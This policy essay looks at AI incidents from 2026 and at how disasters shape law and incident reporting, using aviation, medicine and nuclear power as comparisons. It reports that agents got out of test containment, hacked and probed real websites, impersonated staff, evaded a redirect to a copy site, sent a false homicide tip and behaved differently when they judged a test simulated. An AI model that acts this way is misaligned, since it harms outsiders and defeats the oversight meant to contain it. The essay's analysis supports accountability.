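The false homicide tip that Anthropic's Claude model sent to Philadelphia police did little harm. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. But detection took about ten weeks, and Anthropic took up to two more weeks to tell the police. The department called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

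*Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates nineteen of the twenty visa applications to August, after Anthropic had published its first report on models reaching real systems from tests. This timing is more awkward for the company, which had learned a lesson about hacking tests but had not yet applied it to filling in forms. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then took the much broader step of cutting off live web access for internal evaluations. Anthropic said this would last until it had confirmed that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

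### The evaluators' own failures

The UK government's AI Security Institute had similar problems, finding 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. Unlike Anthropic, the institute had deliberately given the models internet access.

By October, testers had much less excuse for surprise, because OpenAI had explained in August that impossible tasks and extreme persistence had helped cause its breach. Neely (2026) reports in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs then gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group. They probed the site for weaknesses and impersonated the group's staff, though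 Epoch AI reports in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* that they reached no private data.

Trajectory redirected the agents to a local copy of the site. They worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's IP address and went back to it twice. Like OpenAI after its July outage, Trajectory had blocked one route without changing what made the agents look for another. A manager had also gone on medical leave, which left a gap in oversight.

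Both organisations published reports on 13 November, though no regulator had required them to. Trajectory described its own mistakes in detail. Epoch proposed that evaluators get consent before a test, monitor it while it runs and report fully afterwards. Neely argues that each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish. That seems plausible, but this pressure would be absent when the victim never notices the incident, as with the break-ins at the organisations Anthropic contacted.

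### More incidents, or more searching

Reports of AI incidents rose sharply after July, but developers were also searching much harder for them. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out in September with six new reports. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found activity by OpenAI's agents when it investigated, according to Willison.

Suppose developers had 100 incidents in the spring and detected 5% of them, then had 40 in the autumn and detected half. The public would see reports rise from 5 to 20 even though incidents fell by 60%. The reports would be the same if there had been 400 incidents in the autumn and detection had stayed at 5%. As in Edmondson's hospital problem, the reports alone can't show whether incidents rose or fell.

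Sorting incidents by when they happened helps a little. The August visa applications and the October attacks on Epoch's site show that the behaviour continued after the July warning, regardless of how much effort went into detecting it. A recent month with few known incidents is much weaker evidence that the behaviour has stopped. The false police tip took ten weeks to detect, so some autumn incidents may not come to light until winter.

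Giving every model the same test is a fairer way to measure progress. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic says it is unsure how far this improvement applies outside simulations. Whenever the newer models acted harmfully, their output had first described the environment as simulated.

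Developers could also run one fixed search over each month's transcripts and publish the number of incidents per million runs. They would also have to report the kinds of task, since hacking tests cause far more incidents than most tasks, and keep running the old search alongside any better one. Anthropic has already searched 481 million transcripts, so much of the tooling exists.

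## When an accident changes the law

Developers could publish monthly incident counts now, but a company with bad numbers has a strong incentive to wait. A law could require all of them to publish. Legislators tend to pass safety laws after something has gone wrong, although most accidents don't change the law.

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon explained why attention is rarely enough to change the law. He described policymaking as three streams that develop mostly separately. The first is the problems competing for officials' attention. The second is the policy proposals that experts, civil servants and lobbyists refine for years, often before anyone is interested. The third is politics, which covers who holds power, what organised groups want and what mood legislators think the public is in. A law changes when somebody brings the three together during a short "policy window".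 A disaster can open the window by making a problem impossible to ignore, but it can't supply a workable proposal or a willing majority.

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill helped Congress pass a general law on oil spills that it had argued about for more than a decade. One obstacle had been whether the law should override stricter state laws. In March 1989 the tanker ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Seventeen months later the Oil Pollution Act became law, based mostly on ideas older than the spill. It raised the amounts that shipowners could have to pay and required new tankers to have double hulls.

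### What makes an event count

Kingdon called such a disaster a focusing event but defined the term loosely. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, defined it in a way researchers can apply to cases. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, lists his conditions. The event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at practically the same time.

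Under this definition, a near-miss can be a focusing event because it can reveal a possible harm. But a near-miss that only the company knows about doesn't meet the last condition, however alarming it was. Birkland uses the term *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will hold people's attention.

DeLeo and colleagues add that an event tends to have more influence when people say nobody could have foreseen it. Saying so shifts the blame from officials to chance, so a minister can support a new law without explaining why there wasn't one already. A law can therefore pass without anyone admitting that the accident was foreseeable. But lawmakers who treat an accident as unforeseeable have less reason to ask who ignored the warnings.

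### Attention without learning

A new law may not make people any safer. In 1992 Peter May distinguished three things that people can learn from a failed policy. They can learn about tools, for example that surprise inspections catch more than scheduled ones. They can learn that they misunderstood the problem, as when a government stops blaming drivers for crashes at a junction and starts looking at its layout. Or they can learn political tactics, such as which argument moves undecided legislators. A campaigner can become very good at political tactics without learning any more about the danger.

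Birkland tests for learning by looking for a sequence of steps. Attention to the problem rises, groups mobilise and discuss its causes, and legislators or regulators then adopt a policy that addresses something the event revealed. A policy adopted without that discussion, or unrelated to the failure, is probably copied from elsewhere or symbolic. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters mainly send more money to existing programmes.

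The contrast between hurricanes and earthquakes shows how much legal change after a disaster depends on who is already organised. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland compared *New York Times* stories about the two from 1990 to 2002. All but 13 of the 376 hurricane stories were about an actual hurricane, while 210 of the 345 earthquake stories appeared when there was no earthquake to report, and many discussed the risk of a bigger one. Earthquake scientists and engineers keep talking between disasters, so they have proposals ready when one comes.

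Even so, the government responded to both hazards mostly with relief money. Birkland found that from 1988 to mid-1996 the main federal grant programme for reducing future damage received less than 2% as much money as general disaster relief. A 2005 study by a building-safety council estimated that each dollar spent on reducing damage returned four dollars. The grants became available only after a disaster, when residents wanted their old houses back quickly. Politicians gain more from handing out relief than from preventing damage, because voters don't see prevented damage.

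Aviation security has a mixed record, though it is often treated as the success story. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, Congress passed a security law within two years. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, many people suspected another bomb, and that autumn Congress passed more security measures, including a requirement that the Federal Aviation Administration certify the companies that screened passengers. The agency had still not finished the certification rule on 11 September 2001. Ten weeks after that day's attacks, a new law moved screening to the federal government.

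The three aviation laws built on one another. This fits a finding DeLeo and colleagues report from other research, that repeated experience of the same problem creates an opportunity for policy change, which a single event seldom does.

The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 drew enormous attention, but most of the changes that followed came from the regulator and the industry rather than Congress. People had already taken sides on nuclear power, and the harm was hard to see because a radiation dose can't be photographed the way an oiled seabird can. Supporters pointed out that the reactor building had held, while opponents pointed out that half the core had melted. Something similar happens after American school shootings, which DeLeo and colleagues cite as events that win attention but rarely change the law. Each side floods the debate with its own version of the problem, partly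 to keep the other side's off the agenda.

### Who gains from a crisis

Politicians compete to explain a crisis because their careers depend on which explanation people accept. *Crisis exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) examines 15 such contests and distinguishes three positions. Some people say the event was only an unfortunate incident and that nothing needs to follow from it. Others call it a grave threat to a sound system and support the people in charge. A third group treats it as proof that the system was deeply flawed and demands new people or new policies.

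After a disaster, political opponents contest both office and policy, and the same side need not win both. A government can survive by abandoning the policy that caused the disaster, or can fall while the policy stays. Boin and colleagues look for what affects the outcome, including whether the cause seems to lie outside the leaders' control, how long they have been in power and what sort of inquiry follows.

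Two European elections show how much a government's explanation of a disaster matters. In August 2002, floods swept eastern Germany while Chancellor Gerhard Schröder was behind in the polls. Nobody blamed him for the rain, he took visible charge of the relief, and he narrowly won the next month. In March 2004, bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed more than 190 people three days before a Spanish election. The government insisted that Basque separatists were responsible while evidence pointed to Islamists, and it lost. Voters might have forgiven the government for failing to prevent the attack, but they had less reason to forgive a convenient explanation that was discredited within days.

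Boin and colleagues chose notable cases, and 15 of them are too few to separate these influences. Their framework is better for identifying which story each party wants believed than for predicting whose story will be accepted.

### Rules made in a hurry

*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in industrialised democracies. It starts from the financial crash of 2008, the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 and the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011. The responses ranged from cosmetic measures that hid inaction to tighter standards, stronger incentives, more transparency and reorganised agencies.

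The same accident can lead to opposite policies. After Fukushima, Germany ordered its oldest reactors offline within days and passed a law that summer to close all its reactors by 2022. France ordered safety reviews and kept its reactors. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement, and its government had recently postponed an earlier plan to close the reactors. German engineers had not discovered anything about their reactors that French engineers had missed about theirs.

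An accident can help people pass a policy they already wanted, even one that has little to do with the accident. The standard example is the move of America's disaster agency, FEMA, into the Department of Homeland Security. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the September 11 attacks exposed failures of intelligence and national security, while the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon was reasonably good. Congress nevertheless put FEMA into the new department and took away its work on preparedness. The FBI and the CIA, which had far more power to prevent an attack, stayed out because they had more political allies than FEMA.

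Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, and in 2006 Congress gave FEMA its preparedness work back. Birkland is cautious about blaming the reorganisation, because FEMA had been declining since early 2001 and Katrina might have overwhelmed a better agency.

TWA Flight 800 is a clearer case of a rule aimed at the wrong cause. New security measures came three months after the 1996 crash, but investigators concluded in 2000 that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded, most likely because of an electrical fault. The FAA issued its rule on making such vapour less flammable in 2008.

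Legal scholars disagree about whether to restrain this kind of lawmaking. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In 2005 Roberta Romano argued that its rules on company boards were old proposals with little research behind them, which their supporters had pushed through in the panic. One remedy is to have such laws expire unless legislators renew them. John Coffee replied that investors get reform only after a crisis, because industry lobbyists are better organised the rest of the time. An expiry date would give the lobbyists another chance to defeat a reform after public attention has faded.

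Whether legislators should wait for a full investigation depends on how much better the later law would be and how likely it is to pass. Suppose a well-designed law would prevent $100 million of harm a year and a rushed one $60 million. If legislators wait a year for the investigation, there is a 40% chance that they will still pass a law. Waiting would then prevent $40 million of harm a year on average, less than the rushed law would, so they should pass the rushed law.

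Now suppose that the rushed law misses the real cause and prevents only $20 million of harm. Waiting looks better, unless legislators can fix the law later. If they have a 25% chance of replacing it with the good one, the rushed law is worth 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 100, or $40 million, the same as waiting. Critics of hasty laws usually assume that bad laws are hard to replace, while defenders assume that the chance to legislate passes quickly. Both are often right, so a quick law that does little more than order an investigation can be a sensible first step.

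### Four descriptions of the July breach

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026 meets most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. It was sudden to nearly everyone outside the company, nothing quite like it had happened before, and it did limited harm to one victim but suggested that much worse was possible. Officials and the public learned at the same moment who was responsible. It was unusual in that the facts arrived in instalments from July to September. OpenAI's slowness kept the story in the news for longer than a full account on the first day might have.

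People who described the event as a loss of control had expected one. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Kahn and Forlini that the event was clear evidence that society doesn't know how to build more powerful agents fully safely. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI renewed calls for an international ban on superintelligent AI. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said that powerful systems "can go rogue" and that the government needed authority to shut them down.

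Security specialists were more inclined to see an **ordinary cybersecurity failure**. Dan Guido of the firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations told Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, that his field had anticipated something like this, though he had expected criminals to cause it. He wanted better containment, monitoring and alignment of the models. Nguyen took the danger of the models seriously, so this description and the first can both be true. The two descriptions differ on whether the incident was mainly about the models or the people who ran them.

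The third description was **company hype**. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) compared OpenAI's account to a product demo. She also borrowed the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so advertises a product while warning about it. She didn't think OpenAI had staged the breach, but she thought people who feared rogue AI were repeating the advertisement.

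The fourth was **competition with China**. Hugging Face's security staff had tried American models while investigating the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked some of the work, so the staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University concluded that the United States needs to match China's open models, which users can download and run themselves. Six days after OpenAI's disclosure, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share open security tools. Platformer judged it mostly a lobbying effort, since the government was considering sanctions that could restrict access to Chinese open models. Robert Trager of Oxford instead expected governments to restrict open models and then owe people more protection: "Disarming people creates an obligation to defend them."

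Each description serves someone's interests. Talk of rogue models suits both OpenAI and the campaigners who predicted them. Security firms sell containment, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. These interests help explain why so few people changed sides after seeing the same facts, though they don't make any of the claims false.

How an accident is described also affects the law. On 22 July, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems and to report safety incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick objected that a kill switch is meant for a machine that is too powerful, whereas the problem was that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and built its test environment badly. She wants audits of how companies test, liability for harm to outsiders and mandatory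 incident reports. She also warns that rules chosen in a rush are hard to undo, citing the cookie notices that are still common on the web.

She is mostly right about the shutdown power, because OpenAI's responders were able to stop the tests in July once they decided to. But the company later found a version of the models that it had missed, so a duty to be able to halt everything has some use. The bill's reporting duty is one of the measures Klonick asks for.

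Few of the proposals ready in July fit what had happened. Governments had concentrated on testing models before release, but the breach came from models in use inside the company, one of them unreleased. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called this a blind spot. Toner (2026), in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, proposed running the same tests every quarter on each company's best model, released or not. In the longer term, she suggested stationing examiners inside AI companies, as regulators do at large banks. She also called an incident like this an "open secret" that developers had long expected.

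### What the public thought

Only one pair of poll results allows a fair comparison of Americans' views on AI in the autumn of 2026 with their views in the months before the breach. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm. Quinnipiac described this as little changed from its 30 March poll.

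That is weak evidence that the breach didn't change opinion. Two national polls of ordinary size can't reliably detect a change of less than about four or five points. More importantly, the question was about daily life. Someone could become much more worried about AI agents attacking companies and still think AI will help them with their shopping.

The other results describe opinion after the breach without showing any movement:

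- **Survival:** Quinnipiac University found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.
- **Source of harm:** In the same poll 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.
- **Independent standards:** 86% supported requiring developers to meet them, even if that slowed development.
- **Pace:** Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) carried an AP-NORC poll with that result. About three-quarters of Democrats agreed, and about half of Republicans.

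In Quinnipiac University's poll, 30% wanted developers to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The difference between that combined 77% and the 64% doesn't show a trend, because the two polls asked different questions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from mid-September, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

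Such broad support makes it politically safer for legislators to act, but it doesn't make them act. Americans have long told pollsters they favour background checks for gun buyers, yet the law has hardly changed. The AP-NORC poll suggests one reason the same might happen with AI. Few people thought either party was better at handling it, so neither could expect to win many votes by acting first.

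### What was already under way

Much of the political activity that people credited to the breach had begun in the spring. Anthropic's Mythos model, which appeared in April, was so good at finding security flaws that it alarmed national-security officials and financial regulators. By July the Trump administration had already dropped much of its hands-off approach.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Part played by the breach |
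|---|---|---|
| Early June | An executive order invited developers to give the government 30 days' access to models before release | None |
| June | Export controls forced Anthropic to disable Mythos and Fable for about two weeks | None |
| Mid-July | The White House was reviewing a proposal for a self-regulating standards body | None at the start |
| 22 July | Lieu and Moran unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act | Probably the timing, hardly the contents |
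| 27 July | Nvidia launched its alliance for open security tools | Large, alongside the dispute over Chinese models |
| 28 July | AI company staff published a letter on pacing AI development | Unclear at first, larger after August |
| September | Company leaders called for a slowdown | Partial |
| 3 November | Democrats won both houses of Congress | Small |

Lieu and Moran almost certainly drafted their bill before the breach, since revenue thresholds and daily penalties take time to work out. Kingdon expected policy windows to work this way, and it doesn't count against the bill. But it means the bill isn't evidence of what legislators learned from the breach.

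The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. Nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed it, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The main concern in the letter was that AI progress would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, which safety researchers had worried about for years. The letter came only a week after the breach was disclosed, so the breach is more likely to have added signatures than to have inspired the text.

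The evidence that the breach mattered is stronger after 26 August, when the reviewers from METR and Redwood Research published their account of how the agents had cooperated. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had signed the letter, called the attack a wake-up call because of that cooperation. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team there, wrote that the right response was to act as if the incident had happened to Anthropic, and tied this to his support for pacing. Both men already worried about AI, so they hadn't changed sides, but they were citing details that nobody outside OpenAI had known in July.

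In September Amodei called publicly for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In July neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had responded to the breach by asking for regulation, so this was a shift for Altman at least. Investors called the talk of slowing down an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies wanted rules to hold back smaller rivals. They may be right about the motives. A pause that binds everyone does the leading companies little harm and protects their lead, whereas OpenAI's pause in training after the breach put it at a disadvantage because its competitors carried on. A call for collective restraint is therefore weaker evidence of learning than restraint that a company adopts alone, to its own disadvantage.

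President Trump rejected a slowdown on the ground that China would gain an advantage, an argument that was available long before July. The breach didn't change his position on the pace of AI development. His administration had changed its mind about testing models before release, but it did so after Mythos.

AI was an issue in the November elections, though much of the campaigning was about data centres and jobs. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the result made strong AI legislation much more likely. If so, the breach may affect the law mainly through an election that it barely influenced, because the politics shifted while the problem was still fresh.

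Congress passed the aviation security law ten weeks after the September 11 attacks, but it was still discussing bills ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The law that followed the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill took seventeen months, and the same delay would put a law on the breach in December 2027. The new Congress will have been in session for almost a year by then, but a bill would still need Trump's signature.

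## Protected reporting and independent investigation in aviation, medicine and nuclear power

A law requiring AI companies to report their failures would also have to settle what happens to whoever reports them. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have worked on that problem for about fifty years. They have tried protecting people who report, keeping some findings out of court, and having investigations done by people with no stake in the outcome.

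### The near-miss before TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 was flying through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington, when a controller cleared it for the approach from 44 miles out. The captain thought this allowed him to descend at once to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only much closer to the airport. A few minutes later he noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for part of the route. He discussed it with his crew and decided the clearance still allowed 1,800 feet. The plane hit a mountain at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

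Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach at night, missed the mountain, and realised what they had done only after landing. They reported it through a new United programme that let pilots disclose errors anonymously and without risking punishment.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, described United's response in its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). The airline contacted the Dulles tower and came away believing that controllers would in future wait to give this clearance until planes were about 30 miles out. It also went over the chart with several of its pilots, who all read it correctly, and decided that it had nothing to recommend to the regulator, the FAA. It then sent a reminder to its own crews, but nobody warned TWA.

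NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains the crash by the lack of any system for passing such a warning to other airlines, which is true but incomplete. The FAA had known for several years that pilots and controllers disagreed about what these clearances meant, and the NTSB listed the FAA's failure to clear up the confusion as a contributing cause. On the morning of the crash, another airline's captain approaching the same runway asked the controller for the minimum altitude and landed safely. The FAA was in a better position than United to remove the ambiguity for everyone.

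Witnesses also told the NTSB that people did not report unsafe conditions to the FAA because they feared punishment.

### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The FAA set up a protected reporting programme in May 1975. It soon recognised that pilots would not trust the agency that could suspend their licences, so it asked NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

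Anyone can file a report, and reporters write their names on a strip at the top of the form. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter with questions. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy, removes identifying details from the account and destroys the original. The analysts include retired pilots and controllers, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

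The receipt matters if the FAA learns of the error some other way, such as from radar. It can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But according to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it, and meets these conditions:

- The violation was not deliberate.
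- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

When someone reports a safety problem to NASA, the FAA may not use the report itself to punish anyone, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. NASA passes those reports on with the names attached. The FAA says that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

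People filed about 400 reports a month with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023. The total had passed 2.3 million by April 2026. NASA has sent out more than 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, a summary of the first three months, the FAA and others responded to 108 of the first 130 alert bulletins. NASA says the reports contributed to a 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit activity at critical stages of flight. It acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

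### What the reports cannot do

The FAA advises against using the ASRS database to measure trends. NASA does not check most of the reports, and nobody knows what share of incidents they cover. Even senior pilots misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence, and some reporters may write mainly to play down their own fault. NASA may lack the staff to make full use of the reports it receives. Some years ago the system's director told InvestigateWest, an American news organisation, that the system's funding had been flat since 1997. At that time NASA fully processed only about 20% of the reports.

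NASA has no power to correct the problems reported to it, so the system depends on others to act. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. Investigators counted 85 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concluded that the FAA had neither properly analysed the available data on close encounters nor acted on local controllers' concerns.

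Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that, by the board's analysis, controllers often relied on pilots to keep clear of other aircraft by eye. Because this had repeatedly worked, a busy controller had more trouble noticing when it was failing. The regulator had the data in 2025 and did not use it, whereas the other airlines in 1974 had lacked the warning.

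### Danish and American hospitals

Denmark introduced protected reporting for air traffic controllers before it did so for hospitals. Until 2001, controllers who reported a mistake risked punishment, and the air traffic service received about 15 reports a year. A new law made reporting compulsory, kept the reports confidential, and protected controllers who reported promptly. The service received 980 reports the following year. As in Edmondson's hospital study, reports almost certainly rose because people were less afraid to make them.

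The Danish Act on Patient Safety, which took effect in 2004, applied protected reporting to hospitals. It requires staff to report events that harmed or could have harmed a patient, and requires hospital owners to act on the reports. Employers, the health authorities and the courts may not punish somebody for reporting. A patient can still complain about the mistake, and the authorities can investigate it using the medical records. Danish patients can claim compensation without proving that anyone was at fault, so they need the confidential report less than an American patient who has to prove negligence.

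Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can voluntarily send its analysis of an error to an approved "patient safety organization". A patient's lawyers generally can't obtain that analysis or use it in court, though they can still obtain the medical records. In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals in the Medicare programme worked with one of these organisations. The national database meant to pool their lessons opened only that year. Until then, an American hospital could easily have been unaware, as TWA was, of a danger that others in its field had already identified.

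Legal protection also cannot get an event reported if nobody recognises it. In 2012 the same inspector general reported that hospitals' own reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff had not considered most of the missed events reportable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a comparison of nine American industries, reports that an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA. Bird strikes are easier to recognise because they often leave a dent or a dead bird. The false police tip that Anthropic took about ten weeks to find was more like the missed hospital events.

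### What a court may hear

American law bars NTSB accident reports from lawsuits for damages. The board's rules interpret this ban narrowly. Juries may not hear the board's conclusions about the cause, but they may see investigators' factual reports, and NTSB staff may testify about facts. The families of crash victims can therefore use the flight recorder data, but they have to prove fault with their own experts.

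An airline's engineers can more easily help investigators work out what went wrong because the board's findings can't decide the lawsuit. The board can also name a probable cause on less evidence than a court would need.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international treaty on civil aviation, states that the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. It also requires governments to keep witness statements and cockpit recordings from being used for other purposes unless the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. Annex 13 does not prevent separate prosecutions. After the Concorde crash of 2000, a French court convicted Continental Airlines of involuntary manslaughter because a metal strip from one of its planes had burst the Concorde's tyre. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2012.

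The American rule gives a company much less protection than a rule that kept the whole report out of court, because the facts can still be used as evidence. If the American rule had applied to the Hugging Face breach, plaintiffs could still have used the record of the 27 June alert, but not a board's opinion that OpenAI's staff should have stopped the test.

### Apologies with and without compensation

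Thirty-nine American states and the District of Columbia have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. Most of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy, not admissions of fault. Legislators hoped that patients who received an apology would be less likely to sue.

In a 2019 article in the *Stanford Law Review*, Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi tested whether state apology laws reduce malpractice liability, using a large insurer's data on eight years of claims against 90% of the physicians in one specialty. The laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment among physicians who did not regularly perform surgery, but made no substantial difference among surgeons.

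The likely reason is that a patient usually knows when an operation has gone wrong, but may learn of a missed diagnosis only from the apology. The patient's lawyer can't use the apology as evidence but knows what to look for. The study had no data on which doctors apologised, so it measures the effect of the laws, not of apologies in general.

The University of Michigan's health system got a better result by doing much more than apologising. From 2001 it began to investigate patients' injuries promptly, tell patients what it found, and offer compensation when its care had been at fault. When it believed the care had been reasonable, it explained why and defended itself in court. Allen Kachalia and colleagues published the results in 2010:

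| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient visits, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The average monthly cost of liability fell by about 59%. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan in the later years, and the study had no comparison group, so the programme may have caused only part of the drop. A later study of four Massachusetts hospitals with similar programmes found that some did better on claims or legal costs and none did worse.

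Hospitals have at least been able to tell patients about their mistakes and offer to pay without being ruined by lawsuits. Michigan had an advantage because it insured itself and employed its own doctors, so the organisation that admitted the mistakes also saved the legal costs. A frontier developer is in much the same position when it knows whom its model has harmed.

### A public board and a private peer review

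The NTSB became fully independent of the transport department, which includes the FAA, in April 1975. Seven months later, it faulted the FAA in its report on the TWA 514 crash. The NTSB can't make rules, but it publishes its recommendations, and the transport department has to answer each one within 90 days.

The NTSB can also examine more causes of an accident than a court does. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver over Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Arizona. The NTSB found that the driver had been watching a phone, but it also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of drivers. It reported that Uber's software had not been designed to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks.

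The NTSB's weakness is that it depends on the companies it investigates. It invites airlines, manufacturers and unions to join its inquiries as "parties" because they have the specialists. It excludes their lawyers and insurers, but RAND, a research organisation, warned in a study around 2000 that companies facing large lawsuits had a conflict of interest. The parties partly check one another, since a pilots' union will object if a manufacturer blames the crew. In an inquiry into an AI model that had broken out of a test, the developer might be the only party that understood the model.

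Nuclear utilities chose a more private approach. In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years, watch people work, and grade the plant. INPO keeps the reports confidential, but it has shared the grades with the utilities' chief executives at an annual meeting, and the industry's insurer considers the grades too. In a 1994 book, the political scientist Joseph Rees called the utilities "hostages of each other" because an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all.

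Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules in the same period, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed to the decline.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticised its management for years, but the company changed only after the regulator acted. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the utility a scathing assessment, and the utility's top executives left soon afterwards.

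INPO and the NRC both missed corrosion at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open in 1977. In 2002 workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has a great advantage over an accident board because it visits plants before anything has gone wrong, when staff have less to defend. But outsiders can't check whether a plant fixed what INPO criticised. When a consumer group requested INPO reports held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could keep them secret.

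### What secrecy costs

Protected reporting can protect people from discipline when they repeat the same mistake. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, but according to Wei and Heim only 23 of some 800 railway companies took part, and some withdrew because they thought it ineffective. The large freight railways objected that workers could break a rule repeatedly and escape punishment by reporting it each time. Norfolk Southern agreed to a limited trial only in 2024, a year after one of its trains derailed and burned in East Palestine, Ohio.

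The railways have a point, because the aviation system's five-year condition counts only violations that the FAA has found. NASA could not identify a habitual offender either, since it keeps no names. Defenders of protection usually reply that nobody would have filed the reports without it, so the regulator has lost nothing. That is convincing for pilots, whom the FAA can also catch by radar, but less so when the wrongdoer holds nearly all the evidence, as an AI company does.

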